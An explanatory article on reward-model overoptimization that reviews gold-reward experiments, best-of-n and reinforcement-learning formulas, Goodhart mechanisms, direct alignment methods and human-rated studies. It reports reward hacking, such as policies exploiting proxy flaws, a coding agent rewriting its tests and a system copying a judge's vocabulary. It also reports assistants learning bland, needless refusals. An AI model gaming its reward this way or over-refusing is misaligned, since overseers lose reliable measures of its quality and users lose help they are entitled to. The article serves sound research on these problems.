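# Smooth overoptimization curves: what gradual decline under a proxy reward shows about how proxies break

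## What does an overoptimization curve measure, and what is disputed about it?

Overoptimization is a failure that appears when developers tune a language model to score well on an imperfect measure of quality. The measure is usually a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. At first the answers improve as the score rises, but past some point they get worse while the score keeps rising. An overoptimization curve plots answer quality against the amount of optimization, and experiments since 2022 have found that simple formulas fit these curves. Some researchers take this regularity as a sign that developers can predict and control the failure. Others think the regularity reflects the weakness of the optimizers in those experiments.

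The effect is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

### Training on preferences

Preference training starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. For any prompt the model assigns a probability to every possible response, and in this setting researchers call it the policy. Nobody can write down a formula for a good response, but people can usually look at two responses and pick the better one. Labellers make thousands of such comparisons, and developers train the reward model to reproduce them. The standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the scores r(A) and r(B) of two responses into the probability that a judge prefers A:

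P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores one point higher, the judge picks it about 73% of the time, and if A scores three points higher, the judge picks it about 95% of the time. Only the difference between scores matters, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary.

Developers have two common ways to put the reward model to work. Best-of-n leaves the policy alone: the policy writes n responses, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable, and the cycle repeats. Many developers also subtract a penalty for straying from the starting policy, with a coefficient β that sets its strength:

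average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting policy

The proxy reward is the score that the optimizer tries to increase. It can come from a reward model, an AI judge or an automatic checker such as a set of unit tests. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that all of these are flawed because they compress many features of a response into a narrow score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may score the same. An exploit is a specific output or action that earns high proxy reward but has low real quality. Some exploits are crude. For example, *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) reports that popular reward models gave high scores to responses with no punctuation and to responses with random text in the middle.

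### The vertical axis

To draw a curve, experimenters need a second score that they can treat as the truth. Fitting a formula would take a great many human ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models on comparisons labelled by this "gold" model, optimized responses against a proxy, and then scored the results with the gold model to get the gold reward. They shifted the gold reward so that the starting policy averages zero and scaled it to a variance of one, so a gold reward of 0.5 is a gain of half a standard deviation. Each point on a curve is an average over many responses, so it does not show how bad the worst of them are.

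Overoptimization here means the range past the peak in gold reward, where more optimization raises the proxy reward but lowers the gold reward. The proxy can overstate improvement long before the peak. For example, if a policy's proxy reward has risen by two points and its gold reward by one, the policy is still getting better, but by less than the proxy indicates.

### The horizontal axis

The amount of optimization is harder to define, but it is usually measured by the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. To estimate it, researchers sample many responses from the optimized policy, divide each response's probability under that policy by its probability under the starting policy, and average the natural logarithms of these ratios. The result is in units called nats and is zero when the two policies are identical. Because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance,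 most curves use its square root, d.

For best-of-n a short calculation gives the value. Let u be the share of the starting policy's responses that score below a given response. If the policy draws one response, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For that response to win among n, the other n − 1 must all score lower, which makes it n·u^(n−1) times as likely to come out of best-of-n as out of the starting policy. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio, log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). For the highest of n uniform draws the average of log u is −1/n, and so

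KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

| n | KL (nats) | d |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 |

The last step of the table takes sixty times as many samples and adds about four nats. The formula also uses only ranks, not rewards, so an excellent reward model and a useless one give the same KL at the same n. The horizontal axis therefore measures how much selection took place, not whether it helped.

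The derivation assumes that two responses never tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that in general the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence. In the extreme case where the policy always gives the same answer to a prompt, best-of-n returns that answer too, so the true divergence is zero however large n is.

KL has a more serious limit as a measure. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without changing either score. Gao and colleagues point out that a very small, well-aimed change could also alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL. They found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a similar effect, and they advise against using KL to compare different methods, though it gives clean trends within one method.

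### Four ways for a proxy to fail

An imperfect proxy explains why real quality rises more slowly than the score, but not why quality would fall. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms, which differ in whether they explain such a fall.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, the highest-scoring candidates are partly good and partly lucky. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but a team that picks the tallest candidates will get less skill than it would expect from their height. For the simplest case, where the goal and error are independent and normally distributed, Gao and colleagues calculate that each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average, Var(goal)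 / (Var(goal) + Var(error)) points of the goal, or half a point if the variances are equal. This fraction is always positive, so this kind of noise alone never makes the goal peak and then decline as proxy reward rises.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection goes beyond the range in which the proxy tracked the goal. A wind gauge may read too low in winds above its design limit, so anyone who uses it to judge storm damage will misjudge the worst storms. In a reward model, the same might happen with answer length. If longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues expect this mechanism to be the main cause of the downturn in their curves.

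That attribution is in tension with *Embedded Agency*, which describes extremal Goodhart as a sharp change in behaviour and therefore harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant's account allows for both gradual and sharp change. In one version, the proxy is a simplified fit, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relationship, and the error can grow gradually because the omitted terms matter more as selection moves toward extreme values. In the other, the relationship itself changes at a boundary, and there may be no warning before that point.

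Causal Goodhart occurs when someone optimizes a proxy that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. Test marks correlate with learning, for example, but a teacher who alters the marks doesn't help students learn. Similarly, longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers need more words, in which case padding an answer makes it longer but not better.

In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with different goals causes the proxy to break down. In the standard example, which may be a legend, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and some people began to breed cobras to collect it. Gao and colleagues use the term for a policy that actively manipulates its proxy. They did not expect to see this in their experiments, because their models were not capable enough.

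### The two readings

One reading of these curves is that proxy failure is gradual and predictable, and therefore controllable, since a developer who can forecast the peak can stop optimizing before reaching it. Much of the support for this reading comes from Gao and colleagues, who set out to predict how far developers can safely optimize against a learned model. They chose their best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held up in a later test at n = 60,000.

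The adversarial reading treats optimization as a search for the proxy's flaws, and a smooth curve as a sign that a weak search has found few of them. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, argued for this view of optimization in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), which calls the reward model the helper and the model being trained the main system. Training reinforces whatever raises the helper's score, including fooling the helper, so "exploiting the helper is part of the training objective of the main system". FAR.AI also argued that there is nearly always something to exploit. Its leading example was KataGo, a superhuman Go program. FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of KataGo's computing power, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. Playing Go is very different from grading prose, and FAR.AI conceded that the result may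 not carry over, but the researchers had chosen Go because they expected such programs to be unusually hard to exploit.

According to the post, the likelihood of an exploit depends on the main system's incentive and ability to find one. Reinforcement learning on a reward model makes the incentive high from the start, and ability grows with computing power and knowledge of the helper. The model doesn't have to scheme, because the post allows that the "adversary" may be a fairly stupid process, such as the ordinary gradient descent that trains the network. This sense of "adversarial" is wider than the one Gao and colleagues use.

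Best-of-n is a weak search because it can return only responses that the starting policy already writes occasionally. If the policy produces some exploit once in a billion responses, only about one in 17,000 batches of 60,000 responses will contain it. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, because it can make a rare response common once the policy has produced it. Gao and colleagues warn that their trends may break down when models become able to manipulate the proxy. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that more capable models already exploit their measures in more sophisticated ways.

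The best short defence of the manageable reading is a forum comment on FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. The commenter wrote that "normal RLHF is pretty fault tolerant and degrades pretty gracefully with lack of robustness" (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure described above). The reasoning is that developers keep collecting labels while they train. When the policy finds an exploit, labellers see it and mark it down, and the next version of the reward model stops rewarding it. The reward model only has to be right about the responses that the current policy writes, and each batch of labels makes a little more optimization safe. On this view, a fragile reward model requires extra labels but does no worse harm. The commenter also thought that larger models needed fewer labels, and saw no particular reason for that to reverse.

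A reply in the same thread argued that the extra labeling could be enormous. If people have to correct most exploits one at a time, the number of labels needed might grow exponentially, whereas it would grow only linearly if the reward model generalized well. The reply added that deliberate adversarial training had improved models but left them vulnerable, and that it was unclear why the incidental training that comes from correcting exploits should do better. Both sides agree that reward models have flaws and that policies will find some of them, but they disagree about whether human correction can keep up.

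*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* predicts that large-scale reinforcement learning will make reward hacking worse, but suggests that the growing supply of real examples could make it easier to work on than most alignment problems.

### What the manageable reading assumes

A smooth curve supports the manageable reading only together with four assumptions.

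1. The gold reward tracks what people want. Labellers can prefer a response that merely looks right, and Gao and colleagues recall a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. Their setup leaves out any such mismatch between labels and intent. Writing as leogao, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a forum post with the paper's title, Gao added that this mismatch plausibly contains most of the difficulty of giving an AI system the right objective.

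2. The measured range covers the range in use. A curve that someone has checked up to ten nats of best-of-n is a forecast for anyone who optimizes further, and for anyone who uses another method.

3. The optimizer does not target the scorer. The curves describe policies that drift toward whatever scores well. A policy that works out how its judge can be misled, or a coding agent that rewrites the tests it is supposed to pass, is doing something else.

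4. The loss past the peak is tolerable. FAR.AI's post imagines a reward model for a self-driving car that gives +1 for arriving, −10 for a crash and, because of a flaw, +3 for circling the block whenever certain stickers appear on the road signs. A car that exploits this flaw wastes its passenger's time and kills nobody. The assumption is that the flaws of real reward models are mostly of that sort.

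## What did the 2022 gold-reward-model experiments find?

### The setup

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used the training setup of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that the company had tuned to follow instructions. Their gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from that project. The proxies were smaller networks of the same design, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

Gao and colleagues made 100,000 comparisons to train the proxies and set aside a tenth of them for testing. For each comparison, a policy answered the same prompt twice and the gold model scored both answers. The answer with the higher gold score always counted as preferred, so the labels had none of the inconsistency of human judgements.

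Most of the experiments used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, first trained on human-written answers. For reinforcement learning, the team used PPO (proximal policy optimization), an algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in one update. They mostly used its default settings and left out the KL penalty, except in one experiment on the penalty itself. For best-of-n, they drew one large batch of answers per prompt and used it to calculate the average result for every smaller n. Neighbouring points on a best-of-n curve therefore share data, which makes the curve look smoother.

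The curves also average over many prompts, and results for a single prompt are much rougher. The paper's appendix gives an example in which the prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and the proxy has 12 million parameters.

| n | Winning answer, in brief | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe | 0.03 | −0.02 |
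| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy reward rises with each row of the table because a larger batch changes the winner only when it contains an answer with a higher proxy score. The gold reward rises, falls and then rises again. The gold model scores "pothole" above "sponge", the correct answer to the riddle, so it is a fallible measure of correctness.

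### The two formulas

Gao and colleagues tried several formulas on all their curves and settled on one for each method. In both formulas, R is the average gold reward and d is the square root of the KL divergence.

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The researchers fit the coefficients α and β to each curve. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial slope, and β determines how strongly the curve bends downward. In the reinforcement-learning formula, α is the gold reward at d = 1, because log 1 is zero.

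For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which is zero at the peak, d = α/2β. The gold reward there is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the value of d at the peak.) The gain falls back to zero when α − βd = 0, at d = α/β. This is twice the value of d at the peak and, since KL is d squared, four times the KL.

For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold reward is α − β − β log d. The slope is zero at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold reward peaks at β times d. The gain is gone at d = e^(α/β), which is e (about 2.7) times the d at the peak. Since KL is d², the KL at that point is e² (about 7.4) times the KL at the peak.

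In an example with invented numbers, where best-of-n has α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats or about 1,400 samples. At 10 nats, or about 60,000 samples, the gold reward is 1.16, about 7% below the peak. With numbers like these, best-of-n would not lose the whole gain in practice, because that would take 25 nats, or about 200 billion samples for each prompt.

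Nothing comparable slows optimization in reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the steps. If a run peaked after 1,000 steps, then by the formula it would lose its entire gain by about 2,700 steps. After that, the policy would score worse than it did before training, and neither formula limits how far the score can fall.

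On the other hand, both curves are fairly flat around the peak. A developer who stops when d is half its value at the peak keeps 75% of the maximum gain with best-of-n and 85% with reinforcement learning. A rough estimate of the peak may therefore be good enough, which supports the view that overoptimization is manageable, at least for the average gold reward.

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n are awkward to compare because they use KL so differently. In *Lecture 9* of his course on post-training, Lambert puts the KL in the reinforcement-learning curves at about ten times that of best-of-n. The methods look much more alike when Gao and colleagues plot gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL. In that plot, reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between the two rewards but later reaches a higher peak in gold reward.

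### The test at 60,000 samples

Many formulas with two adjustable numbers can fit a simple hump, so a good fit alone doesn't prove much. The paper's strongest result is its advance prediction for best-of-n. Gao and colleagues chose a formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it still held at n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They couldn't have picked the formula to fit the new data because they didn't have it yet.

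Although the test uses sixty times as many samples, d, the variable in the formula, rises only from 2.4 to 3.2, so the test extends the curve by only 30%. It also uses the same policy and the same kind of search.

The evidence for the reinforcement-learning formula is weaker. In the version published in 2023, Gao and colleagues say they chose this formula after seeing all the data. They then fit α and β to the early part of each curve and checked the fit against the rest. This tests whether the coefficients hold at larger d, but the later data had already influenced their choice of a logarithm.

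The logarithm also has a known flaw. The formula's slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero, which would mean that the first tiny change to a policy improves it at an unlimited rate. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" acknowledges that the formula probably fails there. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) gave a sensible slope at the start but substantially worse predictions at larger d. The paper also tests a power law, R = d(α − βd^γ), with a third adjustable number γ. The best fits had a small γ, which makes the power law nearly the same as the logarithmic formula. If γ is 1, it is exactly the best-of-n formula. Both formulas can therefore be seen as members of a single family, in which the curve for reinforcement learning bends more gently.

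The 2022 experiments support a smooth, hump-shaped curve whose later part a developer can estimate from its earlier part, but they don't show that the logarithmic formula is the curve's true shape. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, later fit that formula to win rates judged by GPT-4 and found that a quadratic in d did about as well.

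### Larger proxies and larger policies

With the policy and the amount of data held fixed, the coefficients changed smoothly as the proxy grew. For best-of-n, both α and β followed roughly logarithmic trends, so each tenfold increase in proxy size shifted them by about the same amount. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed, and β accounted for nearly all the effect of proxy size. In both cases β fell as the proxy grew. Lambert notes that with larger proxies, the gold reward peaks later and declines more gently. Because the coefficients changed smoothly, Gao and colleagues could forecast the peak gold reward for proxies of different sizes.

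Under the reinforcement-learning formula, the position of the peak is very sensitive to β. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, again invented numbers, the peak is at 7.4 nats. Reducing β by a fifth, to 0.4, moves it to 20 nats. A modest improvement in the proxy therefore allows much more optimization before the gold reward starts to fall, but a modest error in estimating β misplaces the peak by a wide margin. Such an error does less harm because the curve is fairly flat near its peak. A developer who stopped at 20 nats when the true peak was at 7.4 would still keep 82% of the maximum gain.

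Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, testing each with a proxy of 12 million parameters and with one of 3 billion. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was almost the same size. If greater capability made a policy better at finding the proxy's flaws, the larger policy should have peaked at a lower KL or shown a wider gap.

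This is weak evidence against the adversarial reading. The paper tested only two policy sizes and lists a closer look at policy size as future work. Both policies also learned by the same algorithm, and the larger one moved less far in KL over the same number of steps. The paper suggests that a larger policy may simply be a more accurate model of the human-written answers it was first trained on, which would make it better at writing answers but not at searching for high proxy reward.

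### The KL penalty and repeated retraining

In these experiments, the KL penalty that developers use to limit overoptimization had little effect on the gold reward at any given KL. It only made training level off sooner, so a developer could have got the same gold reward by leaving the penalty out and stopping early. The penalized policies reached a higher proxy reward at the same KL, which widened the gap between the two scores.

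A commenter on the forum post by Gao and colleagues found it odd that policies trained with a KL penalty and policies stopped early had the same gold reward but different proxy rewards. The commenter reasoned that these can't be the same policies, so the penalty must have a different effect from early stopping that happens not to change the gold reward. The commenter expected the equivalence to break down once a proxy became nearly as good as the gold model. One author had no firm explanation, but guessed that penalized runs need many more steps to reach the same KL, and that something strange happens in the extra steps.

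Another commenter on the post asked whether the team had quantified the equivalence. A team member replied that they had only observed that the gold curves overlap, and that they were less confident in this result than in the others. They had seen the same behaviour in some other environments but not in all settings. The result is therefore a reason not to rely on the penalty, but it doesn't prove that the penalty is useless. PPO already discourages large changes from one update to the next, and for unexplained reasons this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did.

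Gao and colleagues did not test repeated retraining of the reward model on fresh comparisons, but they worked out what their formula would imply for it. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k rounds of d/k each, with a new reward model in every round. Suppose also that the distances simply add up, and that α and β stay the same from round to round. One round then adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the gold reward, and k rounds together give

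R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining over k rounds raises the gold reward by βd log k compared with a single round of the same total length d. If each round runs to its own peak, the final peak is k times as far out and as high as the peak of a single round, so four rounds would bring four times the gain.

That can't continue indefinitely. For a fixed d, the formula predicts that the gold reward grows without limit as the rounds get shorter, because each round starts near zero, where the slope is unrealistically steep. The authors note that the result can hold only up to some maximum k and that the formula must break down below some minimum distance, which they did not determine. They left testing both assumptions to later work. The calculation supports the forum argument that regular relabelling makes more optimization safe, but it assumes that each new reward model is as sound on the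 policy's current answers as the first was on the original answers. That assumption would fail if the policy drifted into answers that are harder to judge.

### Results that were not smooth

The experiments did not produce a good formula for the proxy reward. Plotted against d, it looked like a straight line but bent slightly, and a linear fit worked badly. The formulas that fit the gold reward predicted proxy rewards that were too low when extended to larger KL. This matters in practice because developers see the proxy reward throughout training, while the gold reward is usually hidden.

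Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing, whatever their size. Gao and colleagues checked whether these proxies had merely trained for too few steps. With 2,000 comparisons, the average test loss was 0.686, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss only to 0.684, but a single pass over 8,000 comparisons reduced it to 0.655, so the proxies needed more distinct examples. Above that threshold, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger proxies did not cross the threshold much earlier. Gao and colleagues note that this contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal findings, so it may be an artefact of their setup.

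More data also raised gold rewards and reduced overoptimization, but α and β did not change as cleanly with data as with proxy size. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) have since proposed that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Under this rule, extra comparisons bring quickly diminishing returns when data is the limit.

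Gao and colleagues also left out two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, which performed close to chance and did not follow the trend. The exclusion is reasonable, since a near-chance proxy can hardly show how optimization degrades a useful one. But it means the smooth trends describe only reward models that had learned something about the goal.

Gao and colleagues hypothesized that two proxies with the same test loss would hold up equally well under optimization, whatever mix of size and data had produced that loss. They found weak evidence for this. If it were a general rule, developers might be able to forecast overoptimization from a proxy's accuracy on a fixed test set. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) gives evidence against such a rule. It compared AI judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer at once. The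 reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed comparisons, but in seven of eight matched settings, the judges that answered at once trained policies with a higher peak. The two kinds of judge had also been trained by different methods, so the reasoning may not have caused the difference.

### What the coefficients might mean

In the 2022 version of the paper, Gao and colleagues tie each coefficient to one of Manheim and Garrabrant's mechanisms. They observe that the proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to d. Random noise alone would make the gold reward rise less steeply but never fall, so they interpret the difference between the slope of the proxy reward and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart. They attribute most of β to extremal Goodhart. On this interpretation, the decline in β for larger proxies is a gradual gain in robustness. Causal Goodhart would look much like regressional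 Goodhart in their data, so they could not use the curves to distinguish the two.

Under this interpretation, the retraining formula means that new labels can correct a proxy's errors outside its range (the β part) but do not reduce noise (the α part).

A commenter on the forum post by Gao and colleagues doubted that Goodhart effects would separate so neatly into two terms. A co-author replied that at least some regressional Goodhart separates cleanly, in the case where the proxy equals the gold reward plus noise that meets the assumptions of the paper's proof, but agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry".

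The algebra of the reinforcement-learning formula supports the commenter. When d is less than 1, log d is negative, so the β term raises the gold reward. A term that measured only damage from extremal Goodhart could not do that. The point where the term changes sign also depends on the unit. If researchers measured KL in bits instead of nats, they would get the same curve with a different α, and part of the contribution they had attributed to β would move into α. The best-of-n formula doesn't have this problem, since its β term always lowers the gold reward. But even there, a good fit shows only that the curve has a straight part and a bend, and several mechanisms could produce the bend.

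The paper's 2023 version keeps the interpretation of α but drops the one linking β to extremal Goodhart. It therefore seems safer to treat β as a measure of how quickly a proxy fails under a given method than as an explanation of why it fails.

### What the experiments left out

The 2023 version adds that the method can give only a lower bound on overoptimization, because the gold model is also a reward model and may share flaws with proxies trained on its labels. If a policy exploits a shared flaw, both scores rise and the experiment records an improvement. Gao and colleagues expect the underestimate to grow as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. Some of the apparent robustness of their larger proxies may therefore be due to flaws they share with the gold model.

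The researchers also wanted the results checked in other settings. Every experiment in the paper used the InstructGPT setup, although they had noticed visually similar curves with WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answers questions using a web browser.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" warns, most importantly, that adversarial Goodhart might bring "phase changes that break the trends", and it therefore advises caution in extrapolating from its results. The study could not have detected such a change, because its most capable policy had 6 billion parameters, wrote answers to text prompts, and could not tamper with the proxy that scored them.

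## Does the same curve appear with other methods, models and human judges?

Gao and colleagues tested one family of models and used a neural network to judge quality. Other researchers have found similar curves with different training methods, different models and human raters. In some of these studies real quality fell, while in others it only lagged behind the proxy score.

### Training without a reward model

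Direct alignment methods train a policy on human comparisons without building a separate reward model. They rely on a piece of algebra. Suppose a developer wants the policy that maximizes average reward minus β times the KL divergence. That policy gives each response y a probability π(y) proportional to

π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is the response's probability under the starting policy. Solving for the reward gives

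r(y) = β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + a constant

so every policy is the best policy for some implicit reward. Substituting this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels the constant and leaves an expression that depends only on the policy. Training then raises the probability of each preferred response relative to the rejected one. The policy writes no new responses during training, and no scorer grades them.

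Rafailov and colleagues tested the best-known method of this kind, direct preference optimization (DPO), and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β for each method and size. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL grew. Many of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The logarithmic formula from the 2022 experiments fit these win rates with about half the error of a quadratic in KL, but only about as well as a quadratic in d. Each win rate comes from 256 prompts and has a standard error of about three percentage points, so two similar curves are hard to tell apart. A smaller check with Gemma2-2b and a different dataset showed the same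 general pattern.

Unlike in the 2022 experiments, the size of the policy mattered. Under the same constraints, the 1-billion-parameter models moved much further in KL and began to decline almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO hardly declined. The two results may be compatible, because in direct alignment the policy also serves as its own reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger proxy. Gao and colleagues had found that larger proxies are less prone to overoptimization.

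The decline was not due only to the policy over-learning length. People often prefer longer answers, and DPO exaggerates that preference, so Rafailov and colleagues corrected for length when training the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The correction changed the win rates the model reached at each KL, but the decline remained and may have become worse. Among models of the same size, those whose implicit reward ranked pairs more accurately did not write better summaries, so accuracy on comparisons did not help identify the best policy.

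The paper's explanation is that comparisons cover a tiny share of possible responses and leave the rest unconstrained. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and two labellers disagree about which of the first two is better. If the starting policy gave those two equal probability, DPO fits the labels as well as possible whether it gives them 50% each or gives them 1% each and the third response, which nobody has judged, 98%. In a small simulated task with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

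Direct alignment produces much the same hump-shaped curve, even though it doesn't try out new responses on a scorer and so doesn't search for a scorer's flaws in the ordinary sense. The shape of a curve therefore can't show whether a policy was exploiting its proxy or drifting toward kinds of responses that the data never covered.

### Selection and prompts

Developers can also optimize a system by rewriting its instructions. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares this approach with weight training and best-of-n selection. The paper reports no new experiments with language models. Its main comparison is an exact calculation for an imaginary system with five possible outputs and two alternative proxies:

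| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, d and e, while proxy B badly overrates the most common one, a. Best-of-n works as usual. The calculation represents weight training by shifting probability freely among the five outputs under a KL penalty that gradually weakens. It represents prompt changes by shifting probability in one fixed direction and only up to a limit. Wahi does not claim that real prompts behave this way.

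The average true reward starts at 0.31. Under proxy A, the stand-in for weight training raises it to 0.67 and then lowers it to 0.40. Best-of-n raises it to 0.68 at n = 8, but it falls to 0.29 by n = 100, below the starting value, and eventually approaches 0.10. The stand-in for prompt changes reaches its limit at 0.60, before any real decline. Under proxy B, there is no initial improvement. Best-of-n lowers the true reward to 0.18 at n = 2 and almost to zero by n = 10. The limit on prompt changes doesn't prevent the decline here, and their stand-in finishes with a proxy reward of 0.87 and a true reward of 0.04.

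The hump in the curve thus depends on where the proxy's errors lie. If they are on rare outputs, moderate optimization helps before further optimization hurts, but if they are on common outputs, there is no peak at which a developer could stop. Proxy B's flaw would be easier to notice in ordinary testing because it affects half of the system's outputs, while proxy A's affects only one in twenty-five.

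Distance from the starting policy can't be used to rank methods by risk either. In a simpler example with three outputs, Wahi describes a policy that moves 0.28 nats from the starting policy, in a direction away from the proxy's error, and reduces the proxy's overestimate from 0.33 to 0.15. Another policy moves only 0.013 nats, but toward the error, and the overestimate grows to 0.40.

The paper's evidence from a real system comes from Wahi's earlier work on automatic prompt revision, in which an AI judge checked whether the system's explanations matched the expected reasoning. One revised prompt made the system copy the judge's preferred vocabulary. This raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change, so true performance lagged behind the proxy without falling. In a separate incident, the revision process deleted correct compliance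 rules, but the cause was corrupted labels. These before-and-after observations of one system show an exploit but do not trace a curve.

### People as judges

The same rise and fall had appeared with human raters before anyone fitted a formula to it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3-style models to summarize Reddit posts. To learn how far they could trust an early version of their reward model, they trained policies against it with KL penalties of different strengths. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

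Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the labellers' ratings fell further behind the reward model's predictions, until the reward model was anti-correlated with their preferences and a higher score tended to mean a worse summary. The team published samples from a policy at a KL of 250, far beyond the ten nats of the later best-of-n test, which it describes as long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, though they still conveyed the rough gist of each post.

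Stiennon and colleagues also found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning gave summaries of similar human-rated quality at the same average reward, although reinforcement learning had moved much further in KL. Gao and colleagues later saw a similar pattern when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward. A better proxy also allowed more optimization when humans judged the results. When Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n with ROUGE, an older metric that counts words shared with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of the reward models.

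However, a larger reward model can be better on average over many responses but worse in a particular way. The team had two reward models choose between a post's title and the same title written twice. The 1.3-billion-parameter model chose the doubled title about 15% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model chose it about 42%.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a similar separation in conversational assistants with up to 52 billion parameters. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They used one model's score as the training reward and the other's only to evaluate the results. The two scores agreed early on but gradually diverged, with the second model giving the lower score. Larger reward models were more robust to this divergence.

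In the same experiments, the reward model's score was almost linear in d. Bai and colleagues reason that if training changes the policy by a small amount ε, the reward changes in proportion to ε but the KL divergence changes in proportion to ε², so the change in reward is proportional to the square root of KL. They took the nearly straight line as a sign that most of their training stayed within the range of small changes.

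Crowdworkers who compared snapshots from different points in training preferred the trained models, but by less than the reward model had predicted. Again, the results showed a lag but no decline. The clearest damage appeared earlier in the project, when many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure.

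The team traced this behaviour to its data. For the harmlessness data, crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two responses, so the reward model learned what to avoid but had few examples of thoughtful replies. A bland refusal scored very well, and the policy learned to give one everywhere. Its harmlessness score had reached the upper edge of the training data while its helpfulness still had room to improve, a difference that a single average score would have hidden.

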